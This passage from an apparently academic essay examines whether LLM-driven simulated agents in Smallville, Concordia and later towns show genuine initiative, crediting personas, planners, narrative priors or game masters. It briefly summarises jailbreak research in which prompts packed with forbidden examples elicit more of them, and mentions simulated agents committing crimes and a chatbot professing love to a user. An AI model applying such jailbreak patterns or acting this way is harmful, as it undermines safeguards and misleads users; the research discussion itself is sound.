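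Klaus's interview shows signs that his interests had grown beyond his persona description. Asked what inspired him most, he named his research and creative writing, then said that he was interested in "the intersection of local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature". He added Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art and community involvement. A designer would be unlikely to give a sociology student this list. Some of these interests resemble those of his neighbours. John Lin works in a pharmacy, and Wolfgang likes mathematical music composition. Isabella similarly picked up an interest in literature from the people around her. Even so, Klaus ended his answer by relating the art and community work to the gentrification of low-income communities, so the new interests had not replaced his old project.

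How far experience can change an agent depends partly on which text the program protects. In Smallville, the traits go directly into the summary description, while the sentences about occupation and progress depend on what the program retrieves. A version of the design in LangChain, an open-source library for building programs on language models, explicitly protects some text, with one field for "permanent traits" and another for a status that the developer does not want to change. In LangChain's worked example, a 25-year-old called Tommie is anxious, talkative and likes design. After a few observations, his rebuilt summary describes a tired and hungry man who is moving into a new home, remembers his childhood dog and is trying to rest despite a noisy road. The summary does not mention design, but "likes design" remains in the line of traits above it. An ambition that a designer puts in that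 line will also remain, whatever the agent experiences.

Other researchers see the fading of a persona as a fault to repair. The system in *ID-RAG* retrieves facts about an agent's identity from a separate store. In a simulated mayoral election, agents with this store recalled their identity better than ordinary generative agents by the fourth time step. This suggests that an ordinary agent's description does lose influence over time, as Park and colleagues expected. But an agent that forgets its identity does not gain a new aim by doing so. For experience to replace the seed description as the source of its projects, an agent would have to drop the composition and take up something that appeared in neither its own description nor its neighbours' descriptions.

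Defenders can also reply that people's projects start from a biography. A real sociology student may write about gentrification because of where she grew up, what her parents talked about and which course she happened to take. She chose none of these, and we still call the paper hers. On this view, a persona paragraph plays the same role as an upbringing, so tracing Klaus's paper to it does not discredit him any more than the student's background discredits her.

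The comparison holds for the causes but leaves out the student's choice of topic. Her background made some topics more likely than others, and she then settled on one. If Klaus's description already named the paper, he never had that choice to make. He would be more like a student whose tutor gives her the topic on the first day. Her work might be excellent, and she might come to care about it, but we would credit the tutor with the idea. If the description said only "studies sociology and cares about social justice", the choice would be left to the model, and a paper on gentrification would need a different explanation.

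Klaus's lunch arrangements may be better evidence of initiative than his paper. He told the interviewer that Wolfgang had given him useful resources for the paper and invited him to lunch with another friend. He also planned to exchange research tips with Wolfgang and with Ayesha Khan, who was writing a thesis on Shakespeare's language. The students' topics may well have been in their descriptions, but nothing Park and colleagues print suggests that the designers also specified the lunch.

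## The view that the planning module supplied the persistence

Park and colleagues' reason for building a planning module also involved lunch. When they gave the model Klaus's background and the time of day and asked what he should do, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each answer was sensible for the time of day, but the sequence was not believable. With the planning module, Klaus ate lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon while reading, worked on his research paper in the library at 1:00 and took a walk in the park at 3:00.

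On this view, the planning module makes the agents persistent. Eddy composes for hours because the program prompted the language model for a schedule and then carried it out. *AI Wellbeing*, a philosophical paper from 2025, also attributes long-term planning in language agents to the larger architecture around the language model, which "allows the system to engage in long term planning".

The three lunches are weaker evidence for a planner than they seem. The prompt Park and colleagues describe contained Klaus's background and the time, but no record of what he had already eaten. A list of the day's events so far might have prevented the second lunch just as well as a planner would. A planner would also set aside the afternoon for the research paper, which the list would not.

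### Eddy's afternoon at three levels

Planning starts with an outline of the day. The prompt breaks off after "1)", so the model has to complete a numbered list of five to eight items. Eddy's outline for February 13th has seven, including getting up at 8:00, going to classes at 10:00, working on his composition from 1:00 to 5:00, having dinner at 5:30, and finishing his school assignments and going to bed by 11:00.

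The program saves the outline in the memory stream. It then prompts the model to divide each item into hour-long blocks, and each block into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Because plans often change, the program works out these details only for the near future. The paper prints the following entries for Eddy's four hours of composing.

| Level | What Eddy is to do |
|---|---|
| Day outline | 1:00–5:00: work on his new music composition |
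| Hour-long blocks | 1:00: brainstorm ideas for the composition<br>4:00: take a quick break, then review and polish the piece |
| Pieces of 5–15 minutes | 4:00: have a light snack, such as fruit or nuts<br>4:05: take a short walk around his workspace<br>4:50: clean up his workspace |

Park and colleagues wanted the finest level for realism. An artist who painted for four hours without moving would look wrong, so the plan should have her gather materials, mix paint and take breaks.

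The outline makes long stretches of work likely before the model has chosen any activity. Eddy's waking day lasts 15 hours, and dividing it among five to eight items gives each about two to three hours on average, so anything on the list will tend to occupy him for a good part of the day. At the finest level, his four hours of composing become between 16 and 48 small actions. The model chose composing once, in one line of the outline, and each later call only divided that activity into smaller parts. Even the snack and the walk belong to the composition only because they were generated under that line. Someone watching the town might credit Eddy with unusual concentration, because all of these actions serve one piece of music.

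The program therefore calls for several hours of steady work on one task. Because persistence within a day is built into the design, it is weak evidence that the agent has an aim of its own.

### When something interrupts the plan

Whenever an agent reacts to something, the program rewrites the rest of the agent's plan for the day. Park and colleagues suggest that a later version could update only the parts that need adjusting, which implies that their version replaced everything after the interruption.

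John's question about the composition shows how loosely a day could follow its printed schedule. He asked it at 4:56 p.m., after seeing Eddy on a short walk, but the schedule had Eddy walking at 4:05 and tidying up by 4:50. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two examples may come from different runs, or an earlier conversation may have led the program to reschedule Eddy's afternoon with a later walk.

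Each time the schedule is rewritten, the project could also drop out of it. If a friend stopped Eddy at 2:00, the model would not have to put composing back into the rest of the afternoon. It probably would if the new prompt began, as many of the program's prompts do, with the paragraph about his wish for more hours to compose. The composing would then continue because of that description of Eddy, since the old schedule would be gone.

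### From one day to the next

Each plan ends at bedtime and the program starts a new outline the next morning, so a plan can't carry a project into the next day by itself. The printed prompt for February 13th includes a numbered list of what Eddy did on the 12th, from his morning routine at 7:00 to getting ready for bed around 10 p.m. The list records completed activities with their times and has no separate place for unfinished work. The composition can continue only if it appears in this list or in the summary description, or if the model generates the idea again.

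The planner still helps indirectly. Tuesday's hours of composing can appear in that list, and the program can also retrieve Tuesday's plan as a memory, so one day's schedule can influence the next. The numbered list may also have an effect, because a model given a six-item account of one day is likely to write the next day's plan in much the same form.

Isabella's party depended even more on what lasted overnight, because none of the daily outlines that the program made on the 13th covered it. Four invited agents liked the idea but never planned to go. They are better evidence for the planning view than Klaus's lunches, because an invitation that was in an agent's memory but not in its plan had no effect on where the agent went.

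No one has reported rerunning the original town with the planning module switched off. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, agents without retrieval and periodic reflection lose coherence within hours of simulated time. The overview credits this finding to Park and colleagues, but they ran the town normally and then hid plans and other memories from agents during interviews. They deliberately avoided rerunning the town with modules switched off because each version would have taken a different course, making comparison difficult.

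### Replacing part of the planner with stored answers

The closest test came from *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tried to save money by not calling the model repeatedly to work out how a character brushes its teeth. This version still prompts the model for a new plan. When the model breaks a plan into small actions, the program stores them with the conditions they need, such as the presence and state of certain objects. If a later plan closely matches a stored one and the conditions hold, the program reuses the stored actions.

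The program treats two plans as the same only if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.97, so "Isabella is heading home" and "Isabella is commuting back home", which score 0.96, count as different plans. But when Klaus wakes up and completes his morning routine, the program finds a matching plan from an earlier morning and has him stretch, wash his face, brush his teeth and leave for the library, without calling the model again. In a second change, Yu and colleagues cut the background material in each conversation prompt from about 2,000 tokens to about 100.

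| Measure | Original program | Yu and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, 3 agents | 4.55 million | 1.42 million |
| Tokens used, 25 agents | 25.4 million | 10.9 million |
| How human the activities seem (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| How human the dialogue seems (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Agents who knew of the party | 13 | 12–17 |
| Agents who knew of Sam's candidacy | 8 | 4–12 |

With three agents, reusing breakdowns alone reduced token use to 40.2% of the original, and the two changes together reduced it to 31.1%. These savings came only after repeated runs had filled the store. With 25 agents, the two changes reduced token use only to 42.7%, because agents in a larger group talk and react more often, and Yu and colleagues did not change the parts of the program that handle reactions and reflections.

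GPT-4 gave the believability ratings and could hardly tell the two versions apart, but this doesn't show that people would also struggle to. The model suspected that the activities came from an AI mainly because of their minute-by-minute detail, a level of planning that Park and colleagues had added to make the agents more lifelike.

Klaus kept his project in the cheaper version. When the researchers asked what he would be doing at 10 p.m., he expected to be finishing his research for a sociology paper on gentrification, almost the same answer he gave in 2023. News of the party and the candidacy spread about as widely as before. Agents use the two finer levels of planning to carry out a project, but its persistence doesn't seem to depend on them. The experiment can't show whether it depends on the daily outline, because Yu and colleagues kept that level.

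Yu and colleagues also counted how many different types of activity the three agents produced over repeated runs. The total rose at first and then stopped growing, so asking for a new plan each morning was not enough to keep producing new kinds of days. Randomness in the model's output mostly changed the wording of activities, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to their profiles. Yu and colleagues concluded that agents in a fixed environment have a limited range of believable behaviour, and that a large enough store could therefore eventually replace all the breakdowns.

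They could widen the range by changing what went into the prompt. In a variation they named "mind wandering", the program added randomly chosen memories. One of these was that the toilet was idle, and Isabella then decided to clean it before her guests arrived for the party and added the job to her plan. The new activity fit easily into the plan, but the idea for it came from a randomly chosen memory.

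The result comes from three agents in a small town where nothing new arrived from outside, and agents in a richer world might take much longer to run out of things to do. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a planning module generates projects.

### Newer towns without a fixed planner

Some researchers have kept the planning module. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, generates schedules and adapts them during the day. It uses larger, slower models for planning than for small tasks such as summarizing chats. Schedules are an obvious choice for a traffic simulation, which needs people to set off at particular times.

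Prompts can now be much longer, so an agent could read a record of its whole day before acting and see, without a schedule, that it had already had lunch. Several simulations from 2026 leave planning out of the fixed sequence of steps, although longer prompts may not be the reason.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents into a model of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, and ran one simulation for 26 game weeks. The agents choose from 19 actions for moving around, taking part in the economy, using memory and talking to others, but none for planning. In a typical two-week run they made about 28,000 tool calls, slightly less than one per agent per game hour, so they had little need to arrange the day in five-minute pieces.

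The town kept going, and the agents earned wages and bought things, but they were less good at noticing when something wasn't working. Between 94% and 97% of their attempts to invite someone to talk failed, yet they showed no measurable shift towards other actions. This looks a little like Klaus's third lunch, since each invitation may have seemed reasonable by itself. It also shows that agents can repeat a behaviour for weeks without pursuing a persistent project. Regmi and colleagues measured wages, prices and wealth, and were not looking for agents with private ambitions.

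*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents optional planning tools, including a to-do list, a calendar and a tool for creating routines, along with more than a hundred other tools. It ran five worlds for up to 15 real days, with identical roles and starting conditions but different models. Some developed stable government and others collapsed. Angelo (2026), reporting for Fortune, describes the world run by Claude as the safest, while the Grok population committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. The availability of planning tools can't explain the difference, since every world had the same ones. It mattered more which model was deciding when to use them and for what.

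Agents can also plan without a planning module. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents search for food in a simple world and can die of hunger or old age. At every step, the model receives the world's rules, the agent's surroundings, recent messages and the agent's memory from the previous step. The first messages are greetings, but by step 398 one agent was announcing that it would collect food, "continuing to support our shared resource pool as part of the rotation schedule". The agents seem to have maintained this schedule through their messages and memories. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task, only a persistent memory and a loop that fed the model's output back to it. Every agent developed a structured cycle of reflecting and planning. The paper attributes such behaviour to the models' training on human writing.

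*OpenLife* (2026) found less initiative at first. Its agents, which have their own websites and online accounts, spent their early days almost entirely reacting to people and to one another. Self-initiated activity stayed low until the researchers changed the system, then grew to make up most of what the agents did. The researchers do not claim that their changes caused the growth. Even so, the early results suggest that memory and contact with others don't always lead an agent to start things, and that some agents need the surrounding program to prompt them.

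### The form of a day and its content

Defenders of the agents' initiative can accept that the module builds in persistence and reply that it determines only the form of the day's plan. Eddy's prompt ends with a request for his "plan today in broad strokes", which would work equally well for a pharmacist. The music comes from the paragraph above that request. This reply convincingly explains why Eddy's afternoon was about music, but it supports the persona view more than the view that Eddy chose to compose.

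The form also suits some aims better than others. Writing a paper fits easily into a three-hour block in a library, but telling people about a candidacy doesn't, because it depends on whom Sam happens to meet. The planning module therefore explains the students' work much better than it explains the party or the campaign, where agents passed the aim to one another in conversation.

Agents also depart from their plans. They stop to talk, and some of Smallville's residents discovered a bar near the cafe and began having lunch there, although the designers had meant it for meeting later in the day. Daily replanning lets agents set an aim aside, as Isabella did when she postponed her party after the news of swine flu.

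## The view that the language model is continuing a familiar story

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people about to give a Valentine's Day party put up decorations, someone with a secret crush finds the nerve to ask the person out, and a man who decides to run for mayor tells his wife. This could explain Isabella's decorations, which neither a persona description nor a planning module readily accounts for.

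The story prior is a language model's tendency, learned from its training text, to continue a situation the way stories usually do. If this tendency is strong enough, a coherent plot in a simulated town need not reflect any character's aims. It may be coherent because the training text contains thousands of similar plots.

### Role play and simulation

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from what a language model computes. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it assigns a probability to every possible next token:

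P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The distribution estimates what would come next if the text so far came from the public internet. When that text describes a character, a likely continuation is something such a person would say or do, so the model role-plays the character. Novels, screenplays, biographies and newspaper articles supply the stock characters and plots. Because the love triangle is a familiar plot, a chatbot with a suitable prompt will start playing the rejected lover. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot claimed to be in love with a user in February 2023.

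A language model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied a part, because it has only the text so far. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot generates answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object at the start as a person would. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well.

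Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, terms from a 2022 online essay. The characters can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none, and it has no stake in whether a character succeeds. A model that writes an ambitious villain's plan will just as readily write the careless mistake that ruins it, because stories about such villains often end that way.

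How far this applies to Isabella depends on what the program has stored. Shanahan and colleagues note in passing that a chatbot playing twenty questions could easily commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. Smallville's memory stream works in much the same way. Once it contains a party from 5 to 7 p.m., later prompts can include that time, so it stays fixed. Their argument is strongest for details missing from the stream, which remain open, as the object does when the chatbot keeps no notes.

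The argument is also about base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the argument applies to fine-tuned models. Smallville ran on a fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning probably contributed to the agents' constant agreeableness.

### What the model added to Smallville

Two of the mistakes in Park and colleagues' interviews came from the model filling gaps. Yuriko believed that her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*, and Isabella claimed that Sam would make an announcement the next day. Park and colleagues trace the first mistake to the language model's world knowledge, which includes an eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

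Yuriko's mistake attaches a fact to a name. Isabella's is more relevant to projects because it supplies the next step in a plot. Candidates in stories and news reports make announcements, so the model is likely to add one to a campaign that lacks it.

Neither case shows the model inventing a project. Park and colleagues found that agents rarely made up whole events and usually admitted when they didn't remember something. Isabella added her detail when answering an interviewer, and the paper doesn't report that Sam announced anything or that anyone went to listen. But if she had told a customer the same thing, the program would have stored it in the customer's memory, and the model's guess would have become news in the town.

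Some gap-filling did affect where agents went. The college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while it was occupied. Park and colleagues attributed this to the fact that dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people. They expected that calling it a "one-person bathroom" would probably solve the problem, so a single phrase in the town's text may be enough to override the usual assumption.

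### One author or several

A storyteller knows what all the characters want. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference that makes. They took 40 characters and 90 social situations from Sotopia, an existing test, and gave each character a private goal, such as buying an antique chair for $80 when the seller is asking $100.

In the single-author version, the model received both characters' profiles and goals in one call and wrote the whole scene, under instructions to act as an "independent scriptwriter". In the separate-agent version, two agents took turns, and each agent's prompt included only its own character's goal. A third version also used two agents but showed each the other's goals and secrets. The researchers ran 450 scenes for each version with GPT-3.5 and another 450 with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model. GPT-4 then scored how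 far the characters had achieved their goals, on a scale from 0 to 10. The goal scores below are for GPT-3.5.

| How the model produced the scene | Goal score | Haggling scenes that ended in a sale |
|---|---|---|
| One call writes both parts | 8.44 | 94% |
| Two agents, all goals visible to both | 7.45 | not given |
| Two agents, private goals | 6.95 | 30% |
| Two agents, private goals, after training on single-author scenes | 7.93 | 93% |

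Human judges also found the single-author scenes more natural than those with private goals, which tended to be wordy and repetitive.

Part of the single author's advantage is that it has access to both characters' private information. In one task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through single-author conversations and 39% of the way through conversations between separate agents. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, each man has a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. In the single-author scene, one of them asks about Jacob almost at once. If he had seen only his own list, he would have had a one-in-five chance of starting with the right name.

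In the haggling scenes, separate agents did significantly worse than a single model writing both sides, even when the agents could see each other's goals, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. The separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely, while the scripted buyers and sellers nearly always came to terms. This fits the story prior quite well, since a scene about a man selling a chair usually ends with the chair sold. However, some of the gap may come from another difference in the prompts. The agents were told that they could leave if they lost patience, whereas the scriptwriter's prompt only listed leaving among the possible actions.

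Zhou and colleagues also reran the scenes with characters who had names and goals but no biography. In this version, the separate agents scored 6.94 instead of 6.95, and the single author scored 8.44 both times. In short scenes with a stated goal, the biography hardly affected the score.

Both models are old, and the gap may have narrowed since, but its cause remains. A single model call that is given both people's goals can write a scene in which both are met, so a successful plan in that scene is weak evidence that two separate agents could have coordinated.

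This matters for Smallville because it is unclear how the program wrote its conversations. Park and colleagues describe a separate prompt for each line, but Zhou and colleagues report from the published code that the initial version used a function similar to their single-author mode. In the snippet they reprint, that function is switched off and replaced by a later one. They don't establish which one was running during the two days of the party. If it was the earlier one, a single call to the model may have written both Maria's invitation and Klaus's glad acceptance, in which case his acceptance was hardly a separate decision.

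Even so, no single model call wrote the whole town's story. In simulations that have one, a game master, which is a model-driven narrator that decides the results of agents' actions, comes closer to doing that. Smallville has inconsistencies that an author who knew the whole story would have had little reason to write, such as Tom planning a conversation at a party he wasn't sure existed. The model's tendency to continue a familiar story operates within one prompt at a time. It can explain why a man who meets a friend in a shop mentions that he is running for office, but for the friend to bring it up later with somebody else, the program had to store the conversation and retrieve it.

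### Narrative habits in newer simulations

Researchers disagree about what kind of story a model tends to tell. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose that models absorb heroes, villains, underdogs and arcs of tension and resolution, and that long conversations drift towards these patterns. The paper reviews other people's experiments. Its claim that the effect grows with length relies on research into jailbreaking, in which a prompt filled with examples of forbidden behaviour gets the model to produce more of it. That research shows a model following a pattern in its prompt, which needn't come from fiction.

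Studies of generated stories and conversations suggest something much tamer. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports this preference in stories by gpt-4o-mini, along with much sameness and cultural stereotyping. It distinguishes bias in plot, the kind relevant here, from bias in wording and representation. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared simulated group chats with human ones and found the simulated ones polite, optimistic and too coherent, with high-status professions over-represented. Conversations in Smallville were similar. Mei often greeted her husband formally and ended their talks with "It was good talking to you as always."

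In the same comparison, topics introduced early dominated the rest of the conversation, a primacy effect. This may have helped the party and Sam's candidacy, which were both in the town from the first morning. Some of their persistence could come from having started first rather than from the agents' commitment. John's rival candidacy began in the middle of a run and would have been a good test, but Park and colleagues did not report how it ended.

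The tameness can't come from stories alone. The chat comparison study examined how often occupations appear in Google's digitized books, as well as the preference data that developers use in fine-tuning, and concluded that both contribute to the tameness.

A larger case is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that governance, religion and mutual aid all appeared there within days. It divides the site's history into tribal bonding on days 1 and 2, institution building on days 3 and 4, and a stable society from day 5. That sequence closely resembles a popular account of how civilization began, and the agents probably did not need to rediscover it through experience. The study also raises the question of whether the social behaviour is genuine or a structural illusion. However, people own these agents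 and post through them, so some of the religion may have started with a human request.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of the training data, as one would expect on the story view. But it also cites research in which agents shift their posts towards whatever other users upvote, a pressure that comes from the site.

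*StoryBox* (2025) uses this resemblance to generate long works of fiction from a multi-agent simulation. It cites Smallville among the research it builds on.

### How to tell a story from a project

The story view fits almost any outcome. When Isabella postponed her party after reading about swine flu, she did what people do in stories about epidemics. Going ahead in defiance would also have been a familiar story, as was her plan to use the party to raise awareness of diabetes. Because the view fits either decision, her postponing the party gives it little support.

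A similar dispute arose over an experiment in which groups of language models settled on shared social conventions. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that such emergent behaviour looks the same as data leakage, in which a model reproduces what was in its training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that such contamination is an important problem for this research but denies that it explains the main findings.

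Researchers could test between the two views by replacing the Valentine's Day party with an invented occasion that has its own rules, described to Isabella in as much detail as before. If she decorated and invited guests because the model knows stories about such parties, she should prepare less for the new occasion, or drift into preparing an ordinary party. If the agents' behavior came mostly from memory and planning, news of the new occasion should spread about as well as news of the party did. Choi and colleagues reran the simulation with different news but kept the party, so their runs don't distinguish between the two views.

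Regenerating answers would take fewer resources. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model's answers to the same prompt vary widely in meaning when it is making something up. A researcher could save the town's state at one moment and ask Isabella twenty times what Sam will do next. If she was guessing when she said he would make an announcement, some of her answers should have him giving a speech or knocking on doors instead. Her answers about the time of the party should barely change, provided that retrieval finds the stored time.

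The results of casting characters against type are unclear. Rigby and colleagues describe an experiment by Yi and colleagues in which models played characters from four moral levels and did worse as the characters became more villainous, replacing subtle malice with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training. Rigby and colleagues blame the training text, which they think contains mostly kind characters. The first explanation seems more likely, since fiction is full of convincing villains and a model that merely continued stories should play them well. If so, the shortage of schemers in simulated towns is mostly a result of fine-tuning.

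Changing an agent's persona doesn't distinguish the persona view from the story view, because both predict that the agent's behavior will change. According to a classroom exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a single word in a personality description can fundamentally alter how an agent acts and plans. The story view predicts this because a different character belongs in a different story.

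### Knowing how and wanting to

Even if the story prior supplied every step of the party, an aim could still have guided Isabella's behaviour, because the source of a skill doesn't determine whether an aim directs its use. A person who knows dinner parties only from films can still want to give one. The films explain why they use candles, and their wish to give the party explains why they light them on Saturday and stop if the guests cancel.

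A practical way to test the second question is to change an agent's aim and keep everything else the same. Smallville provides a rough version of this test. Its agents shared a model and a town, but Isabella prepared a party, Sam talked about an election, and one sentence from a user turned John into a candidate. The agents' actions depended on a stored or spoken aim, even if the model's training data supplied the details.

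Shanahan and colleagues would still attribute the aim only to the character, not to the underlying model. But they accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role play has real effects. A user who has sent money to a swindler's account is harmed even if the swindler was only a role. The stakes are lower in a simulated town, but the guests turned up at Hobbs Cafe whichever description is right.

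Aims that nobody planted are harder cases. If a Smallville resident with no political background had announced that she was running for mayor, the story prior could explain why the idea came up, since small towns in fiction often hold elections. Once the program had stored her announcement, though, it would include it in later prompts as it did Sam's, and she might keep campaigning for as long as he did.

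## Who takes the initiative when a game master narrates events

In Smallville, Isabella could invite people to her party but couldn't make them come, because each guest's decision came from that guest's own prompts. In other simulations, a game master can state in one sentence that a meeting was well attended. The organizer then seems to have shown a lot of initiative, even if she contributed only the wish to hold it.

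### How Concordia settles what happens

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a programming library developed mainly at Google. Its design is based on table-top role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters attempt and one person, the game master, tells them what happens. In Concordia, a language model plays both the characters and the game master.

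1. The game master updates its record of the world and sends the agent the part that the agent can perceive. An agent learns its own location, for example, but not necessarily anyone else's.
2. The game master asks the agent for an action, with a question such as "What would Alice do in the next hour?" The agent replies in ordinary language ("Alice makes breakfast").
3. The game master compares this attempt with its record and writes an event statement, a sentence that settles what happened.
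4. It stores the statement, updates tracked quantities such as money or votes, and works out which other agents noticed. Those agents receive an observation.

Vezhnevets and colleagues write each step as a draw from a language model's probability distribution, p. Simplified, with "~" meaning "is drawn from":

action ~ p( · | agent's state)

event ~ p( · | game master's state, action)

observation ~ p( · | game master's updated state)

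The same p appears in all three lines, so one model can generate both Alice and the world around her, given different text for each role. The model generates an agent's actions and its private notes as sentences, and a sentence counts as an action because the game master treats it as one.

Smallville's program also let the model settle small outcomes, such as whether a coffee machine was now brewing. Concordia's game master can settle much more, including what other people do. To illustrate the format, Vezhnevets and colleagues give "Bob calls Alice" as an example of an attempt and "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond" as an example of an event. But if Alice is one of the agents, the game master has decided for her not to answer the phone. Designers can prevent this, and the library's examples include a component that hands conversations to a smaller game in which the agents speak for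 themselves.

A game master works from its own record of events, while the agents keep their memories separately. The game master is therefore still not quite a single author who writes every character's lines knowing all their goals.

### How an agent chooses what to attempt

Concordia's designers took their account of decision-making from March and Olsen, two theorists of political institutions, who proposed that people generally act as though they had answered three questions:

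1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What kind of person am I?
3. How would someone like me behave in these circumstances?

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this as a chain of prompts. The model answers each question in turn, with relevant memories added to the prompt. The first two answers go into the prompt for the third question, and the third answer becomes the action.

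*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as an actor playing Alice. The actor predicts what Alice would do, and the prediction becomes her action. In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memories include that she is hungry and likes apples, so she probably eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If the actor is first asked when Alice will next eat, and the answer is at a feast in an hour, she is more likely to eat nothing. So the questions a designer chooses can change what an agent does, even when its memories stay the same.

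Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that Concordia's agents "do not make decisions by optimizing". The agents don't need a numerical reward, which a reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to increase. The rational actor of economics imagines several courses of action and picks the one with the best outcome, whereas a Concordia agent continues the text in its working memory. On this account, an agent that spends election day canvassing does so because that is what candidates do, without having compared canvassing with staying at home.

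The paper qualifies this heavily. Agents may look goal-directed if someone prompts them to be, for instance by telling them to act like economists, and a designer could add a component that maximizes a reward. The paper also cautions that powerful agents that don't optimize would not necessarily be safer than ones that do.

The argument is right about the program, because nothing in the basic design computes a best outcome, but it is less conclusive about the model inside. Developers commonly train chat models to produce replies that people rate highly, so optimization may have shaped an agent's answers before the simulation began. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. They treat listing options, predicting consequences and choosing the best as one more procedure that an actor can learn and use where it seems appropriate. They also claim that pattern completion can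 explain everything that reward can, equally well and more simply. But if both accounts fit the same behaviour, watching an agent pursue a project can't show which is correct.

The three questions do suggest looking for a project's origin in the agent's answer to "What kind of person am I?" In Smallville the designers wrote the paragraph each agent started with. In Concordia the designer can supply an age, a gender, some traits and some context, and the model then writes a backstory and a series of formative memories from different ages. If an agent remembers leading a protest at school and later starts one in town, the idea may have come from a memory the model wrote, even if the designer never thought of protests and nothing in the simulated town suggested one.

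The agent also doesn't choose when to act. The game master may send it several observations before asking what it does. Some other designers give agents needs such as hunger or loneliness, so that the characters have their own reasons to start something.

### One invented turn

The following turn is made up, to show how the contributions mix. The designer's premise is that the council of a small town plans to close the library, and that Ruth, a retired teacher, lives there. The game master asks what Ruth does next. The agent answers, "I try to organize a meeting." The game master writes:

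*Ruth books the church hall for seven o'clock. Sixty residents come to hear about the library. When she finishes speaking they applaud, and they choose her to lead the campaign.*

| Part of the story | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The town, Ruth's career and the threat to the library | Designer |
| The occasion to act | Game master, by asking |
| The attempt to organize a meeting | Agent |
| The library as the subject | Game master, drawing on the premise |
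| The hall and the hour | Game master |
| The sixty residents | Game master |
| Ruth's speech and the applause | Game master |
| Her position as leader | Game master |

The agent contributed six words. It didn't say what the meeting was about or give a speech. The sixty residents have no memories or prompts of their own and exist only in that paragraph. A summary of the run would describe a retired teacher who started a popular movement.

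On the next turn, it becomes harder to say who took the initiative. Ruth receives the event as an observation and stores it. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that people may partly work out what kind of person they are from what they have done before ("I do this often, so I must like to do it"). In the same way, Ruth's answer to the second question could become "I lead the campaign to save the library". Such a person writes to councillors, so Ruth does too, and she may keep doing so for weeks. She now has a persistent project. The agent wrote all the attempts, including the first, but the narrator supplied the role that makes them appropriate.

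A stricter game master could take the same six words and write only that Ruth has booked the hall. It would then send the other agents an observation about a meeting at seven, and each would decide in its own turn whether to go. Perhaps three would come. That meeting would be much better evidence of coordination than the crowd of sixty, and it would resemble Isabella's party.

### What designers put into the premise

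Concordia's own examples give the agents less room to start things themselves than Ruth had. In the Riverbend election, five agents live through the day of a mayoral election. Alice and Bob are running, and Charlie is trying to ruin Alice's reputation with disinformation. The designers wrote both candidacies and the smear campaign into the setup, much as Park and colleagues wrote Sam's candidacy into his memory. The other two agents have no particular agenda apart from voting. If either of them organized a debate or exposed Charlie, that would be more interesting than anything the candidates did, but the 2023 paper presents the election as a demonstration and doesn't analyze how these two behaved.

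In another example, four friends are snowed in at a pub, and two of them are in a dispute over a crashed car. Because the setup keeps them together and gives them an obvious topic, an argument about the car would be evidence that the agents can follow a premise, but little evidence that they take initiative.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also planned a feature called keyframes to keep simulations from wandering off the intended topic. It would make agents' actions consistent with a key action or story event set for later in the run. An agent might, for example, call a meeting on Monday because the designer had scheduled a protest for Friday, even though the agent's own history would suggest a different, plausible reason.

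The game master's instructions matter too. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, modified Concordia to simulate agents who could build houses, sell them or sell their building skill under three systems of government, ranging from libertarian to utilitarian. When the game master "cared about" equality, agents seemed to build more houses and trade more skill under the utilitarian system. When it cared about productivity, they seemed to build more and trade more of both houses and skill under the libertarian one. Someone who saw only the number of houses might attribute the difference to how industrious the agents were.

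This is weak evidence, and Dizaji describes the work as exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation. The game master in his version also acts much like a central planner, so its stance may have biased the narration and also served as a policy that the agents responded to. Either way, the instruction that differed between the two conditions went to the game master.

### Stories, simulations and tests

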